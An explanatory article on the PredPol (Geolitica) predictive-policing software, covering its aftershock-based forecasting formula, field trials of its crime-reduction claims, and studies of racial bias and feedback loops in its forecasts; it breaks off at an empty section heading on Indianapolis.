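# PredPol (Geolitica): the evidence on crime reduction and racial bias, and how the product ended

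## What PredPol was and how it made its forecasts

PredPol, short for "predictive policing", was both a software product and the company that sold it. Every day the software gave a police department a map of the small squares of its city where it forecast crime was most likely during the next shift, and the company advised officers to spend their spare patrol time there. Predictive policing uses statistics on past crime to forecast where or when crime will happen, or who will commit it. PredPol forecast only places and times, unlike Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which rated people's risk of involvement in gun violence. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023.

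### Hot spot policing

PredPol refined an older practice called hot spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few small places where much of the reported crime occurs. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), an analysis by The Markup, a technology newsroom, mentions a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. A car that patrols at random therefore spends most of its time where few incidents are reported, and experiments with random patrol found a negligible effect on crime.

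Concentrated patrol did better in a Philadelphia experiment with 120 hot spots, described in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). New recruits walked half of the hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those places had 23 percent fewer crimes than the rest. Few departments can spare that many hours. In an earlier Minneapolis experiment, police struggled to meet a target of three hours a day per hot spot. In *Just Enough Police Presence* (1995), Koper used data on 100 Minneapolis hot spots and found that police had to stop for about ten minutes to keep a place quiet for longer afterward than if they had just driven through.

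Both experiments chose their hot spots at the outset and kept them. PredPol's founders thought this wasted patrol time, because some risk moves. After a burglary, the chance of another one nearby rises for a while, a pattern criminologists call near-repeat crime. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a study for London's Metropolitan Police, reports that in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, more than 100 burglaries between 2001 and 2005 occurred within three hours and 200 meters of an earlier one. It adds that the effect is strongest for burglary and helps less in forecasting other crimes. The founders reasoned that if a department could redraw its list of hot spots every day, the same patrol hours would be spent in riskier places.

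### The company

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and George Mohler, a mathematician at Santa Clara University, founded PredPol in 2012. Their research group had an informal partnership with Sean Malinowski, a captain in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Malinowski told Motherboard's *Minority Retort* that the team saw the practical use of the work only some years into the project. According to Police Magazine, development took six years and involved crime analysts and officers from Los Angeles and Santa Cruz. The LAPD had begun using the forecasts in its Foothill division in 2011. UCLA invested early, and Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol*, a critical history of the product, describes the university as the "lead investor".

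The company advertised steep falls in crime among its customers. By 2015, almost 60 departments were using the software, including those in Atlanta, Fresno and Tacoma, according to a Forbes report cited by the research group Upturn. Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo later found PredPol's output on an unsecured server and used it to confirm that 38 American city and county agencies had used the forecasts between 2018 and early 2021. The Markup calculated that about one in 33 US residents lived in those places, which ranged in size from Los Angeles to Jacksonville, Texas, a town of 13 census block groups. The server also held forecasts of oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field and of protests in Bahrain, which The Markup (2021) left out of its analysis.

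On March 4, 2021, the company renamed itself Geolitica, a blend of "geographical analytics". In its announcement, carried in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Geolitica* (2021), the company said that "predictive policing" had come to include facial recognition and forecasts about individuals, which it did not want to be associated with. It also said that "predictive" had never been the right word, since the software assessed risk. Some customers, it acknowledged, had turned off the forecasts and were drawing their own patrol boxes, using the software only to send instructions to officers and report on where they had been.

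### From a crime report to a printed map

Mohler and colleagues give the fullest account of the forecasting method, which they tested in three LAPD divisions between 2011 and 2013. Both of PredPol's founders co-wrote the paper.

Suppose someone in one of those divisions reports a burglary, and an officer enters the report in the department's records database. Once an hour, a program on the police server encrypts the address, date, time and crime type of each new report and sends them to PredPol's computers. PredPol then uses a Google mapping service to convert the address to a point on the map, which falls into one square of a grid covering the whole division. Each square is 150 meters (about 500 feet) on a side.

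At 4 a.m. the system uses the previous 365 days of crime reports to score every square for each of the coming shifts, which usually last 12 hours. The 20 squares with the highest scores for a shift become its prediction boxes, which PredPol marks for patrol. Before the shift, a commander logs in to a website and prints the map with a list of the nearest cross streets. Officers get their copies at roll call.

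Some of these settings were judgment calls. The researchers picked 150 meters because it was about the size of a city block in Foothill, and Mohler and colleagues say they chose the 365 days subjectively. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) instead describes the software as analyzing ten years of data. Perhaps the commercial version had changed by then. The number of boxes also varied, and Plainfield, New Jersey, received 80 predictions a day.

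The calculation uses only the type, location, and date and time of each past crime. Each department decides which crimes to forecast. The Los Angeles trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, while Plainfield added robbery, aggravated assault and gun crime.

PredPol did not use race, income or names as inputs. The company overstated the case when it said that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. In a segregated city, an address carries a good deal of information about race. The crime reports also included incidents that officers came across themselves as well as those the public called in, so they partly reflected where the police had been looking.

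### The formula

The scores come from seismology. After an earthquake, the chance of further shocks nearby rises and then dies away, and seismologists describe this with the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. PredPol's researchers put crimes in the place of earthquakes. The score of box n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the symbols have these meanings:

- λₙ(t) is the rate at which the model expects crimes in the box at that moment, here in crimes per day.
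- μₙ is the background rate of the box. It does not change with time, and it is high where the past year brought many crimes.
- tᵢ is the time of past crime number i in the box, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since then. The sign Σ means that each past crime in the box adds a term of its own.
- θ (theta) is the number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, on average. As long as it is below 1, a chain of "aftershocks" eventually dies out.
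- ω (omega) sets how fast the effect fades. The average delay between a crime and one that it sets off is 1/ω days.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718, the base of exponential decay.

Unlike simpler near-repeat maps, which use only recent crime, ETAS includes a background rate. This rate stands in for lasting features of a place, such as a badly lit parking lot, but the model estimates it from crime data alone. The published formula also counts only crimes inside each box, so a burglary across the street in the next box doesn't raise the forecast.

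The values of μ, θ and ω have to be estimated, but police reports don't record whether a crime was an aftershock. PredPol used expectation-maximization, a standard method for this kind of problem, which starts from a guess at the three values and then alternates between two steps. The first step calculates, for every crime in the data, the probability that it was a background crime and the probability that each earlier crime in the box triggered it. The second step uses those probabilities to improve the three values. θ becomes the share of all crimes that look like aftershocks, ω becomes one divided by their average delay, and μ, the background rate, becomes the number of remaining crimes divided by the number of days. The program repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

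An invented example shows the formula at work. Box A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, about seven a year, and no recent crime. Box B is quieter, at 0.01 a day, but had a burglary yesterday. Let theta be 0.2, so that five burglaries set off one more between them, and let omega be 0.1 per day. Box A scores 0.02. Box B scores 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), which comes to about 0.028, and it outranks A. If nothing else happens in either box, the lead does not last:

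| Days since the burglary | Score of box A | Score of box B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 14 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

Box B falls behind just before the end of the seventh day. When a burglary could be either an aftershock or background, the estimation divides it between the two. If a second burglary hits box B one day after the first, about 0.018 of the score of 0.028 comes from the first burglary, so the program counts the second as 64 percent aftershock and 36 percent background.

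These scores are small. Even if the model is exactly right, a box that scores 0.028 should see a crime only about once in 36 days. Most prediction boxes will have no crime on most shifts, so an officer finding none does not show that the forecast was wrong.

The aftershock term probably mattered less in practice than the earthquake comparison suggests. In the LAPD's Southwest division, Mohler and colleagues found that 97 percent of one day's boxes were in the same places the next day, and 62 percent were still there 30 days later. The boxes drawn by a human crime analyst, who was following the previous night's crimes, moved far more. Only 27 percent were in the same places the next day, and 3 percent after 30 days. Most of the time the formula seems to have picked places with a long record of crime, so the people living there could expect patrols week after week.

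### In the box

Officers were told to "get in the box" whenever they were not answering calls, but the LAPD's commanders did not tell them what to do there. In its training guide, which MuckRock published in *PredPol manual offers a look into the world of policing pre-crime*, PredPol left that to officers' skill and experience and warned them that a prediction box is not probable cause, the legal ground an officer needs for an arrest. In some cities, officers drove to the box and did their paperwork. An LAist reporter who rode along in Foothill was taken to a box where the view was a vacant lot full of horses. The officer driving admitted that it is hard to send someone to sit where there is nothing to see, and said his job was to remind officers that they were there to prevent crime.

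PredPol used the term "dosage" for the time officers spent inside prediction boxes. At first officers logged this time themselves on the computer in the car, and if they forgot to sign out, the log overstated it. Later the software could calculate dosage from the cars' GPS. PredPol's patent on the method, *Patrol presence management system*, describes a program that tracks each car's position and records the seconds between its entering and leaving a box. If the signal drops out for too long, the program counts the visit as ending at the last position recorded inside the box. For example, a car that reports from inside a box at 8:00, 8:15 and 8:27, and next from somewhere else at 10:45, is credited with 27 minutes.

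### What the evidence has to settle

Two easily confused measures of accuracy recur in the dispute over PredPol. The capture rate is the share of all reported crimes that fell inside a prediction box. The hit rate is the share of predictions that were followed by a matching reported crime. In a hypothetical shift with 20 boxes and ten reported crimes, one of them inside a box and of the type forecast there, the capture rate is 10 percent (one in ten) and the hit rate is 5 percent (one in 20). If the department added 20 more boxes, the capture rate could only stay the same or rise, while the hit rate would probably fall because the model ranked the extra boxes lower. Sellers and critics of the software can therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their case.

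Evaluating PredPol means asking whether its forecasts were accurate, whether acting on them reduced crime, and who was policed as a result. Patrols make the first two questions hard to answer. If an officer sits in a box and no burglary happens, either the forecast was wrong or the officer scared the burglar off, and the crime records look the same in both cases. Testing the forecasts properly requires boxes that no officer visited, and testing the patrols requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. Good results on both tests still wouldn't show how the extra police presence affected the people who lived in the boxes.

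## What field trials and city figures show about crime reduction

PredPol promoted its software with before-and-after figures from its customers. In a press release, PredPol (2013) reported that burglary and car theft had fallen by 12 to 25 percent within six months in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz, its first two cities. It also reported that street violence had fallen by 6 percent during a three-month pilot in North Kent, England. PredPol's *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities* (2014) reported 32 percent fewer burglaries in Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles; 15 to 30 percent fewer burglaries and robberies in Norcross, Georgia; and 19 percent less crime in Atlanta.

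### Before and after

After a department adopts new software, crime can fall for reasons unrelated to the software. Crime varies with the season and from year to year. Departments are also more likely to look for a new tool when crime is high, and crime usually falls after a peak whether or not the tool works. According to PredPol, Alhambra signed up after several years of rising crime in its region.

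The choice of dates also matters, because a company could pick ones that show a fall in crime in either the LAPD's Foothill division or Santa Cruz. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* compared the company's claims with police statistics. Burglaries in Foothill fell by about a quarter from 2011 to 2012, then rose 10 percent in 2013. In Santa Cruz, crime rose 20 percent in 2012, while the software was in use, and dropped sharply the next year.

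According to the 2014 release, Foothill also had a day without crime. In the winter of 2011–12, the division averaged a combined total of about 5.6 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles a day. If such crimes occur independently at that rate, a day with none would happen by chance about once every nine months.

Atlanta offers somewhat better evidence, because most of the city didn't have the software at first. Its police started using it in two zones in July 2013. Over the next 90 days, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Predictive Policing in Action in Atlanta, Georgia*, crime in those zones was 8 and 9 percent lower than in the previous 90 days, while it rose by 1 to 8 percent in the others. PredPol's own account, in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing*, reports falls of 7 and 9 percent, rises of 4 to 9 percent in three other zones,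 and no change in a fourth. The season was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the gap. But nothing in either account suggests that the city picked the two zones at random. The changes in the zones without the software also varied by seven points in the first account and nine in the second, so a zone's crime rate could evidently shift considerably in three months without it.

Some of the praise from police was required by contract. In 2013 the newspaper SF Weekly reported on Alhambra's $27,500 contract with PredPol. According to the passages that Techdirt quotes, the contract obliged city officials to give testimonials when PredPol asked, introduce the company to other agencies, host visitors, and take part in press conferences and trade shows. PredPol's 2013 release carries an endorsement from Alhambra's police chief, which may well have been sincere.

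PredPol also advertised its accuracy. A representative trying to win over the San Francisco police signed his emails with the claim that the forecasts were "twice as accurate" as those of veteran officers. Upturn compared a similar slogan with the results of the company's field trial, in which the software predicted 4.7 percent of crimes and an analyst predicted 2.1 percent. The slogan was true of that comparison, but about 95 percent of crimes still happened outside the boxes the software marked.

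### The Los Angeles trial

That trial, by Mohler and colleagues, is the main evidence that PredPol reduced crime. It ran in three LAPD divisions: Foothill from November 2011 to April 2012, North Hollywood from March to September 2012, and Southwest from May 2012 to January 2013. Each day a police analyst and the algorithm separately drew the same number of boxes. After both maps were ready, a random number generator selected which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike except for where the boxes were, and the researchers did not tell officers or commanders which was which. After dropping the days when an analyst was absent, the researchers had 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's boxes and 261 with the analyst's.

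Mohler and colleagues randomized days instead of places because they expected their hot spots to move. They argue that this kept the officers and crime problems the same under both conditions, whereas two districts would differ even after statistical matching. It also let them measure crime across whole divisions. They concede that patrols on one day might influence crime on the next, but they cite evidence that a patrol's effect fades within about two hours. The blinding may have been slightly imperfect, since only the algorithm's boxes kept returning to the same places.

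Five of the seven authors declared ties to PredPol. Two were its founders, and Short, Bertozzi and Tita sat on its board of advisors. The other two authors worked for the LAPD and Kent Police. These connections are a good reason to check the results, and the authors published enough figures to do so.

### Accuracy

To keep patrols from distorting the result, the researchers tested accuracy on boxes that officers did not have. In Southwest they scored the algorithm on the analyst's days and the analyst on the algorithm's days. In Kent, officers received no boxes at all during 58 days of testing in early 2013. The capture rates were:

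| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day crime map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The algorithm's boxes captured a larger share of crimes than the analysts' boxes in every area tested. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes held 46 of 986 crimes and the analyst's held 20 of 933, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The Kent results are weaker because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, neither Kent district on its own would be significant at the 5 percent level.

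How impressive this result is depends on how well the analysts predicted crime. The Los Angeles analysts spent an hour and a half to two hours a day on their predictions and mostly put their boxes on clusters of recent crimes. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours, largely on where known offenders lived and worked. None of them did significantly better than the seven-day map, which ranks squares by the number of crimes in the past week. Depending on the area, 8 to 19 percent of the analysts' boxes were in places that had no crime during the trial.

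Comparing PredPol with a map of the past year's crime would have been a harder test. The background rate in PredPol's formula is already very close to such a map. Since the algorithm's boxes mostly stayed in the same places, the two maps would probably have overlapped a lot, and a department can make the simpler one with a spreadsheet. In the trial, Mohler and colleagues compared only three-day and seven-day maps. They cite earlier studies on historical data in which models of this kind predicted crime better than standard hot spot maps, so the aftershock term may well improve predictions, but by how much in Los Angeles is unknown. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an overview of the evidence by the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that with place-based prediction in general, it is hard to separate what the algorithm contributes from what a good pin map would do.

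### Where the 7.4 percent comes from

Mohler and colleagues' best-known result is that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent. They did not get this figure by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. They looked at whether crime was lower on days when officers spent more time in the boxes, and fitted a straight line for each kind of box:

crimes per day = a + b × minutes of patrol in the boxes

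Here a is the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles that a division would have on a day with no patrol in the boxes, and b is the change in that number for each minute of patrol. The 7.4 percent follows in four steps:

1. For the algorithm's boxes, b was −0.000978, or about one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes.
2. Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in those boxes, about half an hour per box. That makes 0.6 fewer crimes a day, or a little over four a week. Mohler and colleagues give 4.3.
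3. Their estimates of a for the three divisions were 6.59, 9.36 and 8.98 crimes a day. The average is 8.31 a day, or 58.17 a week.
4. Dividing 4.3 by 58.17 gives 7.4 percent.

So the baseline is a day on which no officer visits the boxes, a condition the researchers never assigned. *Predictive Policing*, a survey of the mathematics by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, shows that the same calculation gives a 3.5 percent reduction for the analyst's boxes. The algorithm's estimated lead over the analyst is therefore about four percentage points.

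CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of crime programs, wrongly presents the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant difference from analyst-led patrol. It rates the program "Promising" based on this one trial. Mohler and colleagues also projected that the algorithm would save $17.3 million a year across the LAPD. That estimate is also relative to no patrol, and they projected that the analysts' boxes would save $8.2 million.

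### Was the algorithm better than the analyst?

Mohler and colleagues found a statistically significant slope for the algorithm's boxes but not for the analyst's. This does not show that the two slopes differ significantly from each other. They did not test that, but their published figures are enough to do so. Per 10,000 minutes of patrol, the slope was −9.78 crimes for the algorithm and −4.66 for the analyst, with standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 4.27 and 5.13. The difference is 5.12, with a standard error of √(4.27² + 5.13²), or 6.67. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of about 0.8, below the roughly 2 required for conventional significance. If the two kinds of box were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than four times in ten.

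A simpler check ignores patrol time and counts the crimes on each kind of day, which is the comparison that the researchers randomized. They don't report it, but it follows from their tables:

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's boxes | Crimes per day, analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 (346 in 62 days) | 5.6 (347 in 62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 (611 in 70 days) | 8.9 (732 in 82 days) |
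| Southwest | 8.4 (981 in 117 days) | 8.4 (986 in 117 days) |
| All three | 7.8 | 7.9 |

The Southwest count for analyst days comes from the accuracy test, which covered the same days. The table of field results omits shifts on which that analyst drew fewer than 20 boxes, and leaving those shifts out would make the overall analyst figure 7.7. When the divisions are weighted equally for both analyst and algorithm days, the algorithm's days had about 1 percent less crime. Chance could easily change the difference by half a crime a day in either direction.

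The trial was too short to rule out a small advantage for the algorithm. A lead of four percentage points would amount to only about 0.3 crimes a day, and detecting that reliably would have taken a trial roughly five times as long.

The 7.4 percent figure has a different weakness, because nobody randomized patrol time. On a busy day officers had less time to patrol the boxes and the division probably had more crime, so crime would appear lower on days with more patrol time even if patrols had no effect. Mohler and colleagues note that the lengths of the stops are consistent with new calls cutting them short. Patrol time also grew during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and the equation has no term for the date. If crime was falling there for other reasons, the decline would look like an effect of the patrols.

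The authors reply that randomization spread this variation evenly across algorithm days and analyst days. That protects the comparison between algorithm and analyst, but not the 7.4 percent figure, which comes from comparing days with a lot of patrol to days with little.

It is also hard to see where the prevented crimes would have been. On the days when Southwest's officers had the analyst's map, the algorithm's boxes held 46 crimes, or 4.7 percent of the division's total, so preventing every one would still have fallen well short of a 7.4 percent reduction. On the days when officers had the algorithm's map, its boxes held 38 crimes, and the difference of eight could be chance. Yet at 4.3 crimes a week, patrols should have prevented about 70 over those 117 days. Nearly all of the other prevented crimes would have had to be outside the boxes, or in the same places after the shift ended. A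 benefit several times larger outside the boxes than inside them is hard to believe, even though Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours, and earlier studies found that hot spot policing also helps surrounding areas.

As supporting evidence, the paper notes that the algorithm's slope was 2.1 times as steep as the analyst's, about what one would expect if the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime. This reasoning is sensible, because if patrols deter crime at all, they should deter more where there is more of it. But the slopes are so uncertain that the data fit equal slopes almost as well.

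### Tests elsewhere

Better evidence that patrolling PredPol's boxes prevents crime comes from an outside economist. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. Until November 20, 2019, its day-shift officers received boxes that PredPol had drawn from records of car burglary, car theft, robbery, assault and reports of shots fired. The department then added home and commercial burglary, and some of the boxes moved. PredPol kept drawing the old set in the background, which gave Jabri squares that the software still rated as high-risk but that officers were not told to patrol.

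When officers received the boxes, there were about three fewer serious crimes per 1,000 boxes each shift, against an average of 9.3, a reduction of roughly 30 percent. Crime did not seem to move to the eight surrounding squares, which also had slightly less of it. The combined reduction in those squares was smaller than the reduction inside the box, which makes the pattern implied by the Los Angeles trial look even stranger.

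Jabri had no record of where patrol cars went, so the estimate measures the effect of sending officers a box, whether or not they visited it. The absolute effect is modest. Each district had 24 boxes per shift, so three crimes per 1,000 boxes comes to about one serious crime prevented per district every two weeks. The study compared these boxes with boxes that officers did not receive, so a human analyst's choices, which it did not test, might have worked just as well.

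Police in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, compared PredPol directly with their own analysts' work. They assigned about half of the city's 25 precincts to PredPol and the others to "critical areas" chosen by the analysts. According to CAF's *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), a set of slides from a Latin American development bank, PredPol marked ten places per precinct and redrew the map every eight hours, while the analysts used a heat map that they updated once a month. In both groups, patrol cars rotated among the chosen places. The two methods predicted crime equally well, and robbery followed a similar course in both sets of precincts. With so few precincts, the test could have missed a small advantage. Still, if redrawing the map every shift had been as valuable as PredPol's founders expected, PredPol should have clearly outperformed a monthly map.

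Montevideo's police had serious trouble delivering the planned hours of patrol. According to CAF, crime fell significantly when they met their targets. The lessons listed on the slides include a full-time patrol unit, financial incentives for officers and constant monitoring of their performance. These measures all have more to do with getting police to the chosen places than with choosing the places. Kent Police later stopped using PredPol, even though the algorithm had outperformed the force's own analyst.

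Trials of other forecasting systems don't settle the matter. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the RAND Corporation ran a randomized evaluation of a model the police department had built. It found no meaningful drop in property crime compared with similar areas, according to R Street Institute. An experiment in Philadelphia used HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, but it compared three ways of patrolling the predicted squares, first against property crime and then against violence. Its results are therefore more useful for deciding how to patrol those squares than how to choose them. R Street Institute also mentions a 2024 systematic review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were randomized, took place in the field and checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

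## What simulations, arrest data and leaked forecasts show about bias

Researchers judged PredPol's accuracy against police records, which the software also used to make its forecasts. If police record a larger share of the crime in some neighborhoods than in others, the forecasts can look accurate and still send too many patrols to those neighborhoods.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use whether or not the police detect it. They mapped drug use by combining a national survey with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents who match the city's census profile. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely nonwhite, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the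 rest of the city.

The researchers then had the algorithm choose squares for every day of 2011. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

That result shows that the algorithm reproduced an imbalance in its data. To test whether patrols could make the imbalance worse, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes recorded in each square on the days the algorithm picked it, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the rest grew. In this feedback loop, police go where the algorithm predicts crime and record more crime there, which raises the next forecast.

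The 20 percent figure was an assumption. If it applied to each day's real count, as the description suggests, the record for even a square that police visited daily would be at most 20 percent too high. That could keep a square on the list, but it is much smaller than the 200-fold gap in arrests, which existed before any software was used. Lum later wrote in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from these records.

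### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far such a loop can go in a simple case. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each past crime record from A and a black ball for each one from B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the neighborhood that matches its color.
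2. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that color. Otherwise it stays the same.
3. The officer draws from the updated urn the next day.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B, but crime is equally common in both places, and the officer discovers a crime on half of all visits. Over 100 days, the officer will visit A about 60 times and B about 40 times, and will discover about 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. The urn will then hold about 90 red balls and 60 black ones, so it is still 60 percent red. In the new records, A again appears to have more crime, but only because the officer went there more often. Chance can move the red share up or down, but on average it stays at 60 percent, however long the patrols continue.

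If crime really does differ slightly between the neighborhoods, so that the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, the urn eventually sends the officer to B every time. But starting from 100 balls of each color, B's share would take roughly 134,000 visits to reach 60 percent, or nearly 370 years at one visit a day. An urn that discards old records shifts faster, and PredPol used only the past 365 days of records. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. Using drug-use estimates for pairs of Oakland neighborhoods, they found that within 1,000 days all patrols went to the neighborhood with more estimated drug use.

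Their correction is to ignore some of the discovered crimes. After each discovery the officer draws a second ball, and the urn gains a new ball only if the two colors differ. In the example above, about 40 percent of second draws are black, so 12 of the 30 discoveries in A count. About 60 percent are red, so 12 of the 20 in B count. The two areas now have equal totals, which matches their equal crime rates. A department that knew which crimes its officers had discovered themselves could filter its records this way before sending them to PredPol, without changing the algorithm.

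Reported crime weakens the feedback loop because a victim can call the police even when the officer is in another neighborhood. Of two Oakland neighborhoods, one had 56.7 percent of the combined estimated drug use. An urn model that counts only crimes discovered on patrol ends up sending every patrol to that neighborhood. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives it 59.9 percent of patrols, and if discovered crimes have only a tenth of the weight of reported ones, 57.0 percent. Some distortion remains because each visit still adds to the record of the place visited. The distortion should be small for burglary and car theft, which officers seldom come across on patrol. In the researchers' simulations of PredPol itself, however, forecasts varied widely between runs, and the software still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included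 many reported crimes.

These models also leave out deterrence. If a patrol prevents burglaries, fewer are recorded in that box and its next score falls. Jabri's study of an unnamed US jurisdiction found that serious crime was lower in patrolled boxes, but it also found signs that recorded traffic incidents increased there. A department's choice of crimes to forecast therefore affects whether patrols raise or lower the next forecast.

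### What victims don't report

PredPol said in its defense that it avoided the kind of data used in the Oakland study. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the news site Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that the company did not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company also said it left out arrest data. Lum replied in the HRDAG post that the Oakland records, much like PredPol's own data, included incidents without an arrest, and that reports from the public can also be skewed.

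Despite the company's advice, some customers forecast drug crimes. The Markup found four agencies that did so between 2018 and 2021: Boone County, Indiana; Clovis, California; Niles, Illinois; and Piscataway, New Jersey. Piscataway received nearly 9,600 of these forecasts, and its police chief did not recall any instructions against them. MacDonald said PredPol gave guidance when it set up an agency's account, and that the agency decided whether to add other crimes later.

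But victims' reports can skew the software's predictions even if officers never discover any crimes themselves. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia. The simulation drew on a survey of about 10,000 residents, which measured how many people in each of 19 districts had been victims of crime and what share of those victims had told the police. That share ranged from 13 to 33 percent. The researchers fitted a model similar to PredPol's to all the simulated crimes, and then to only the reported ones. Each version picked 50 hot spots of one square kilometer every day.

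The version with all the crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The version with only reported crimes gave Usaquén, which had the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate, 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported crimes, got 126 percent. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

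Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for differences in crime reporting by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then had about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because the survey could not show which squares within a district had the most unreported crime. A simple moving average of past crime had the same problems, so the problems came more from the data than from PredPol's formula.

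Unequal reporting left a high-crime district in Bogotá with too few patrols, and in the United States it may push forecasts toward Black, Latino and poor neighborhoods. The Markup cites federal surveys in which white victims were less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. A gap of that size can't by itself explain very large differences in patrols. But it could determine whether PredPol marked a particular box, since the software marked only the highest-scoring ones.

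Newer simulations have not settled the direction of the bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, uses the same reporting rate for every neighborhood. It acknowledges that different rates would affect its results and that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer runs.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

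PredPol's founders looked for bias in arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, went back to the Los Angeles trial, in which officers received the algorithm's boxes on some days and a police analyst's on others. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them were also directors of the company. Added up across the three divisions, and adjusted for the smaller number of algorithm days in North Hollywood, their figures are:

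| Arrests | Analyst's days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions: Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Whole divisions: Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| Whole divisions: white | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |
| Inside the boxes: Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Inside the boxes: Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| Inside the boxes: white | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

The racial mix of arrests across the divisions hardly changed, but about 95 percent of those arrests were outside the boxes, so a considerable change inside them would barely affect the totals. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled. Of the 100 additional arrests of Black people, 87 were in the Southwest division. A test comparing the two kinds of day within each division found no significant difference in the racial mix, but with so few arrests, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

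The authors attribute the additional arrests to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, and report that arrests per crime were about the same or lower. The crime counts behind this adjustment are puzzling. For Southwest, they report 1,937 crimes in the algorithm's boxes over 117 days, whereas the count in the original trial was 38 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. The larger figure covers every type of crime, but that seems unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

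Even with perfect data, this comparison could show only whether the algorithm was worse than the analysts. Both relied on police records, and the same police divisions patrolled both sets of boxes. If the records exaggerated crime in Black neighborhoods, or if officers were quicker to arrest Black people, the bias could be the same on algorithm days and analyst days, and the comparison would not reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

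Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes they did not, which isolates the effect of the patrols better. Sending officers to a box widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and for traffic incidents. The gaps widened because arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell and arrests of Black people for traffic incidents seem to have risen, though the evidence for the rise is weaker. As with the fall in crime, boxes chosen by an analyst might have had the same effect.

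### A fairer version for Indianapolis

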